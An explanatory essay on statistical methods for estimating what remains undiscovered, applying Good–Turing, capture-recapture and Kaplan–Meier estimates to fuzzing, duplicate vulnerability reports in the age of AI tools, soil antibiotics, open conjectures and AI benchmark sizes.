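The fuzzer found no crash in libjpeg-turbo all week. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains that when no error has been found, the Good–Turing figure is an upper limit on the chance that the next input exposes one, because a first crash would also count as something new. But a tiny chance per input can still be a large risk when there are many inputs. Böhme imagines a client who demands a limit of one in 100 million. OSS-Fuzz was then generating about 10 trillion inputs a day for some 50 projects, or about 200 billion for each. At that rate, an event with a one in 100 million chance would happen about 2,000 times a day in each project.

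Böhme notes that the limit also applies only to inputs the fuzzer can generate. Bugs that no harness reaches add nothing to *f*₁, and neither do logic bugs on paths the fuzzer has already taken many times. A very low Good–Turing estimate is therefore a good reason to stop that fuzzer, but it is weak evidence that the program has no bugs.

False alarms cause the opposite error, making the estimate too high. The models in Snyk's test also reported problems that were not on the list of known flaws. About half of these reports appeared in only one of the five scans, and 14 percent appeared in all five. A tester who applied the estimator to them would conclude that the code held many more flaws. But some or most of the reports may be mistakes, and a model can keep making new mistakes indefinitely. The estimator is useful only after someone has confirmed each find.

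### Overlap between two searchers

When two people search the same target separately, the number of finds they share gives an estimate of the total. If one finds *n*₁ flaws, the other finds *n*₂, and *m* flaws are on both lists, the total is about

*n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*

Suppose Ana finds 20 flaws, Ben finds 15, and 10 of the flaws are on both lists. Ana found two-thirds of the flaws Ben found, so she probably found about two-thirds of all the flaws, which puts the total at about 30. Together they found 25, so about five remain. If they had only three flaws in common, the estimated total would be 100. Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count fish. They tag the first catch, release it, and see how many fish in the second catch have tags.

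The simple Lincoln–Petersen estimate is unreliable for small numbers and gives no estimate when the lists have nothing in common. Chapman's version, (*n*₁ + 1)(*n*₂ + 1)/(*m* + 1) − 1, works better in both cases. It gives 29.5 for Ana and Ben's original lists, and would give 335 if the lists had no flaws in common.

Both versions assume that the searchers work independently and that every flaw is equally easy to find. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, reviews what happens when these assumptions don't hold. In software inspection, the method fails when the lists aren't independent. When some flaws are harder to find than others, the classical estimates are too low. Every estimate of this kind also needs some assumption that the data can't test.

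The error from unequal difficulty can be very large. Suppose there are 100 flaws, 50 easy and 50 hard, and each of two searchers finds 80 percent of the easy ones and 10 percent of the hard ones, or 45 in all. On average they share 32.5 flaws, nearly all of them easy. The formula gives a total of 62, and the two have found 57 or 58 between them, suggesting that about five are left. But more than 40 are left, and most are hard.

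The OpenSSL flaws fixed on 7 April 2026 are a small real example. AISLE had reported five of the seven, and other searchers had reported the remaining two as well as three of AISLE's five. Each side therefore found five, with three in common, and Chapman's formula gives a total of eight. That would leave only one undiscovered flaw in OpenSSL, which is hard to believe given that the developers had fixed 12 others in January. More likely, the teams were using similar tools and found the flaws those tools find most easily.

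Theodoro mentions one project that used capture-recapture to estimate how complete a language model's security audit was, treating each way of examining the code as a separate searcher. Another project used it to count mislabelled data, with several models as judges. That project's margins of error were valid but so wide that the estimate was no more useful than a raw count. The assumption that searchers find things independently is especially doubtful when they are copies of one model with different instructions.

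### How often do two people find the same flaw?

Governments care about this overlap because an intelligence agency that keeps a flaw secret in order to use it risks criminals finding the same one. Two studies in 2017 tried to measure how often this happens, and their results differ widely.

The RAND Corporation, a research organisation, obtained data on just over 200 zero-days from a private group. According to CyberScoop, RAND found that outsiders had discovered 0.87 percent of a stockpile of zero-days after 90 days, 5.7 percent after a year and 40 percent after 14 years. A zero-day lasted 6.9 years on average before it became public.

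Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, counted the serious flaws that at least two separate parties had reported to the same software maker.

| Software | Flaws | Reported more than once | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Android | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| Firefox | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| OpenSSL | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| Total | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

Most of the second reports came quickly. Within three months, the rate was 9.5 percent for Chrome and 20.2 percent for Android, each more than ten times RAND's figure for about the same period.

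The two studies addressed different questions. RAND started with flaws that a skilled private group had chosen to keep, and looked for them in public. Herr and colleagues started with flaws that people had chosen to report, many of which may have been easier to find. Bugcrowd, which runs reward programmes for finding bugs, gave them figures that fit this explanation. It received duplicate reports for 16.9 percent of the most severe flaws and 28.1 percent of those one severity level lower. Herr and colleagues also criticise RAND's data as small and secret, and estimate that RAND had accurate dates for only about 127 of its flaws.

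The study's count of duplicate discoveries could be too low or too high. People stop reporting a flaw once a fix is public, so the count misses anyone who would have found it later. Records are also incomplete. Two teams discovered Heartbleed, a notorious OpenSSL flaw, within days of each other in 2014, but OpenSSL's list credits only one of them. On the other hand, the first version of the study gave rates about three percentage points higher for Chrome and Firefox, partly because it included duplicates that Google's own fuzzers generated automatically. Some of the discoveries may also not have been independent, because when a well-known researcher publishes several flaws in one program, others start looking there too.

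*Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure*, a set of slides by Ablon, Herr and colleagues (2017), gives two possible explanations for a low rate of rediscovery. Either the software has so many flaws that two searchers seldom pick the same one, or the flaws are hard to find. Finding an unreported flaw is a real achievement for a model if flaws are few and hard to find, but unremarkable if the software is full of them. The rate alone can't show which explanation is right.

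### Duplicate reports since AI tools became common

In 2026 maintainers began to complain that far more bug reports overlapped. Willison (2026) quotes Willy Tarreau, who helps handle security reports for the Linux kernel. The kernel's security list received two or three reports a week about two years earlier, and five to ten a day by April 2026. Most of the new reports were correct. Tarreau added that the list was also getting duplicates every day, in which two people had found the same bug, and that this "never happened before".

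Lang (2026), who works on encryption at the Linux company Red Hat, also reported in late April that several independent groups using language models had found the same flaw during its embargo, while maintainers were preparing a fix in secret. In May, Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, complained of "enormous duplication" on the security list, as quoted in Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds*. Under the kernel's new rules, people must report AI-found bugs publicly because others have probably found them too, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says AI bug reports have made the Linux security mailing*.

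In the mailing-list discussion *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (2026), a contributor signing as ROI AI disagreed, saying that a dozen or so reports to one major project had brought no complaint of a duplicate. This is weak evidence against the maintainers' claim. At the 12.7 percent duplicate rate from 2017, twelve reports would include no duplicate about one time in five (0.873¹²), and the project may not have replied yet.

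None of these people gives a rate, and the number of reports explains part of the change. Ten reports can form 45 pairs, and a hundred can form 4,950. If ten times as many people search the same pool of flaws at random, they will produce about a hundred times as many matching pairs. Duplicates could therefore rise from almost none to one or more a day even if the tools are no more alike than human reviewers were.

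Torvalds blames people using the same tools, which is surely also part of the explanation. To that extent, capture-recapture would badly underestimate what remains in Linux, because two models with similar training may report the same hundred flaws and miss the same thousand others. AISLE's August finds in curl suggest that a different system can still find more when the popular ones start to report duplicates.

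### Antibiotics in soil bacteria

Researchers in other fields have estimated what is left by studying how the rate of discovery changes over time. *Streptomyces*, a group of soil bacteria, is the source of more than half of the antibiotics in medical use. Watve and colleagues (2001) fitted a model to the number of new antimicrobial compounds that chemists reported from it each year. The model assumes that the chance of a new find depends on the share of compounds still undiscovered, and that laboratories search harder after a successful year. The best fit put the total at around 100,000 compounds. *Genome Mining Revealed a High Biosynthetic Potential for Antifungal Streptomyces sp. S-2* repeats that figure and says that researchers have identified only a small portion of these compounds.

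If so much is left, the decline in discoveries needs an explanation. Watve and colleagues attributed it to reduced screening, not to a shortage of compounds. *Challenging old microbiological treasures for natural compound biosynthesis capacity* attributes it mainly to the high rate at which screening turns up known substances.

The two accounts are compatible if some compounds are much more common than others. For example, ten antibiotics might account for 99 percent of active soil samples, and 100,000 rare ones for the other 1 percent. A chemist who knew only the common ten would have found almost none of the compounds, yet would have just a 1 percent chance of finding a new one in the next active sample. Good–Turing estimates that chance, while Watve's model estimates the number of compounds. A target can therefore look exhausted to people who keep searching it in the usual way, even if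 it still holds many undiscovered things.

Watve's estimate of 100,000 depends heavily on the assumed link between success and search effort. The data are yearly counts of discoveries, and many different totals can fit them if the modeller is free to adjust the search effort. It is therefore safer to treat the estimate as an order of magnitude.

### How long conjectures stay open

For open mathematics problems, the nearest equivalent of a discovery rate is the time it takes to solve them. Averaging the ages at which old conjectures were solved would give too short a time, because it leaves out those still open. The Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use to study survival, corrects for this. At each age at which a conjecture was solved, the method multiplies the estimated share still open by the fraction of conjectures reaching that age that were not solved then.

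Suppose mathematicians solved one conjecture after 10 years and another after 40, while two others are still open after 20 and 50 years. At 10 years, 3/4 of the conjectures remain open. At 40 years, only two have been open long enough to count, and one of them is solved, so the estimated share still open drops to 3/4 × 1/2 = 3/8. The two solved conjectures took 25 years on average, which would wrongly suggest that most conjectures are solved much sooner than this estimate implies.

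In *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, published by the research group AI Impacts in 2020, Bergal applied the method to conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia. The data fit a curve on which half of the open conjectures are resolved every 117 years, or about 0.6 percent a year. On such a curve, a conjecture that has been open for two centuries is as likely to be resolved next year as one that has been open for a decade. If that is right, how long a problem has been open is weak evidence of how hard it is.

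Bergal warns of several biases. People may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if someone solved it, and a conjecture may have become famous because it was hard. The curve also covers only problems notable enough for Wikipedia, most of which attracted more attention than a typical open question.

The curve can still serve as a baseline for judging how unusual the recent pace is. Of the 68 Erdős conjectures in Epoch AI's benchmark, all open in August 2026, people and models had solved 17 by the end of October. At the baseline rate of 0.6 percent a year, the expected number in three months is about 0.1. The 170-fold difference doesn't measure how much AI has sped up mathematics, because the Erdős problems are mostly less famous than those behind the curve, and some may have needed only a little attention. But no plausible correction to the baseline would close the gap.

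### How many runs does a test need?

A model that fails all *n* independent runs may still have a true success rate *r* well above zero. The probability of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent and solving for *r* gives the highest success rate compatible with the failures at 95 percent confidence, 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

| Runs, all failed | Highest compatible success rate |
|---|---|
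| 1 | 95% |
| 4 | 53% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Epoch AI gives each model four runs per problem, so a model that fails all four might still solve that problem in half of its attempts. Combining the results across problems gives a better estimate of the model's average success rate. If the model failed all 200 runs on 50 problems, that rate would be at most about 1.5 percent. But it could still have an even chance of solving one particular problem, so the test would not show that the model can't solve that problem.

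Rare successes are just as uncertain. In Anthropic's thousand-run search of OpenBSD, one run found the most serious flaw. If exactly one run in a thousand succeeds on average, repeating the whole search for another $20,000 would miss that flaw 37 percent of the time (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). A single success in a thousand runs is also compatible with a true rate anywhere from about one in 40,000 to one in 180.

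Comparing two models takes more targets than most of these tests have. Suppose one model solves 10 percent of the problems of a certain kind and another solves 20 percent. By the usual standards (a 5 percent risk of finding a difference when none exists, and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real one), a tester needs about 200 problems for each model. Giving both models the same problems reduces that number somewhat, but 50 or 68 are usually too few.

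In the first official run of FrontierMath Erdős, GPT-6 Astra settled two conjectures and four other models settled none. If all five were equally good, a single model would still get both successes about one time in five. If we also count the conjecture that GPT-6 Astra disproved over budget, the chance of a single model getting all three is one in 25. The ranking is probably right, but the evidence comes from just three conjectures.

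### Unsolvable, retired and hand-picked targets

All these calculations count every failure against the model, but some targets may have nothing to find. Epoch AI's rough guess is that 10 to 40 percent of its open problems are unsolvable. A model that solves 10 of 50 problems has a success rate of 20 percent, but if 20 of the problems are unsolvable, its rate on the rest is 33 percent.

The search formula gives the chance that a problem is solvable after a model has failed on it. Suppose that chance is 75 percent at first. If a strong model that solves 30 percent of its runs on solvable problems fails four times, the chance drops to 42 percent. If the model succeeds in only 1 percent of such runs, four failures leave the chance at 74 percent. Failures by weak models are therefore almost no evidence that a problem is impossible, even when many developers report them.

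Retiring solved problems from a test list raises the share that is unsolvable. If 12 of 50 problems are unsolvable, they make up 24 percent of the list at first. Once models have solved 20 of the others and those are retired, the unsolvable problems make up 40 percent of the remaining 30, so an equally good new model will solve a smaller share of the list.

Removing problems can also make AI look better. At launch, Epoch AI planned to count a problem if AI solved it but drop it from the benchmark if people did. If AI solved five of 50 problems and people solved ten others, dividing five by the remaining 40 would give 12.5 percent instead of 10. Anyone who calculates such a percentage needs to know which problems were removed and why.

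The largest distortion comes from choosing the targets after seeing the results, as people do when they single out the famous conjectures that AI has settled. A model with a 1 percent chance of solving each of 300 famous problems will solve at least one 95 percent of the time, and a reader who hears only about its successes will greatly overrate it.

A tester who picks programs in which AI models have recently found flaws will get a high success rate, partly because those programs suit the models' methods. That rate is weak evidence of how the models would do on programs that nobody has yet searched with AI. To measure how well models find flaws in software in general, a tester has to draw the programs at random, or at least publish the list before the first run.
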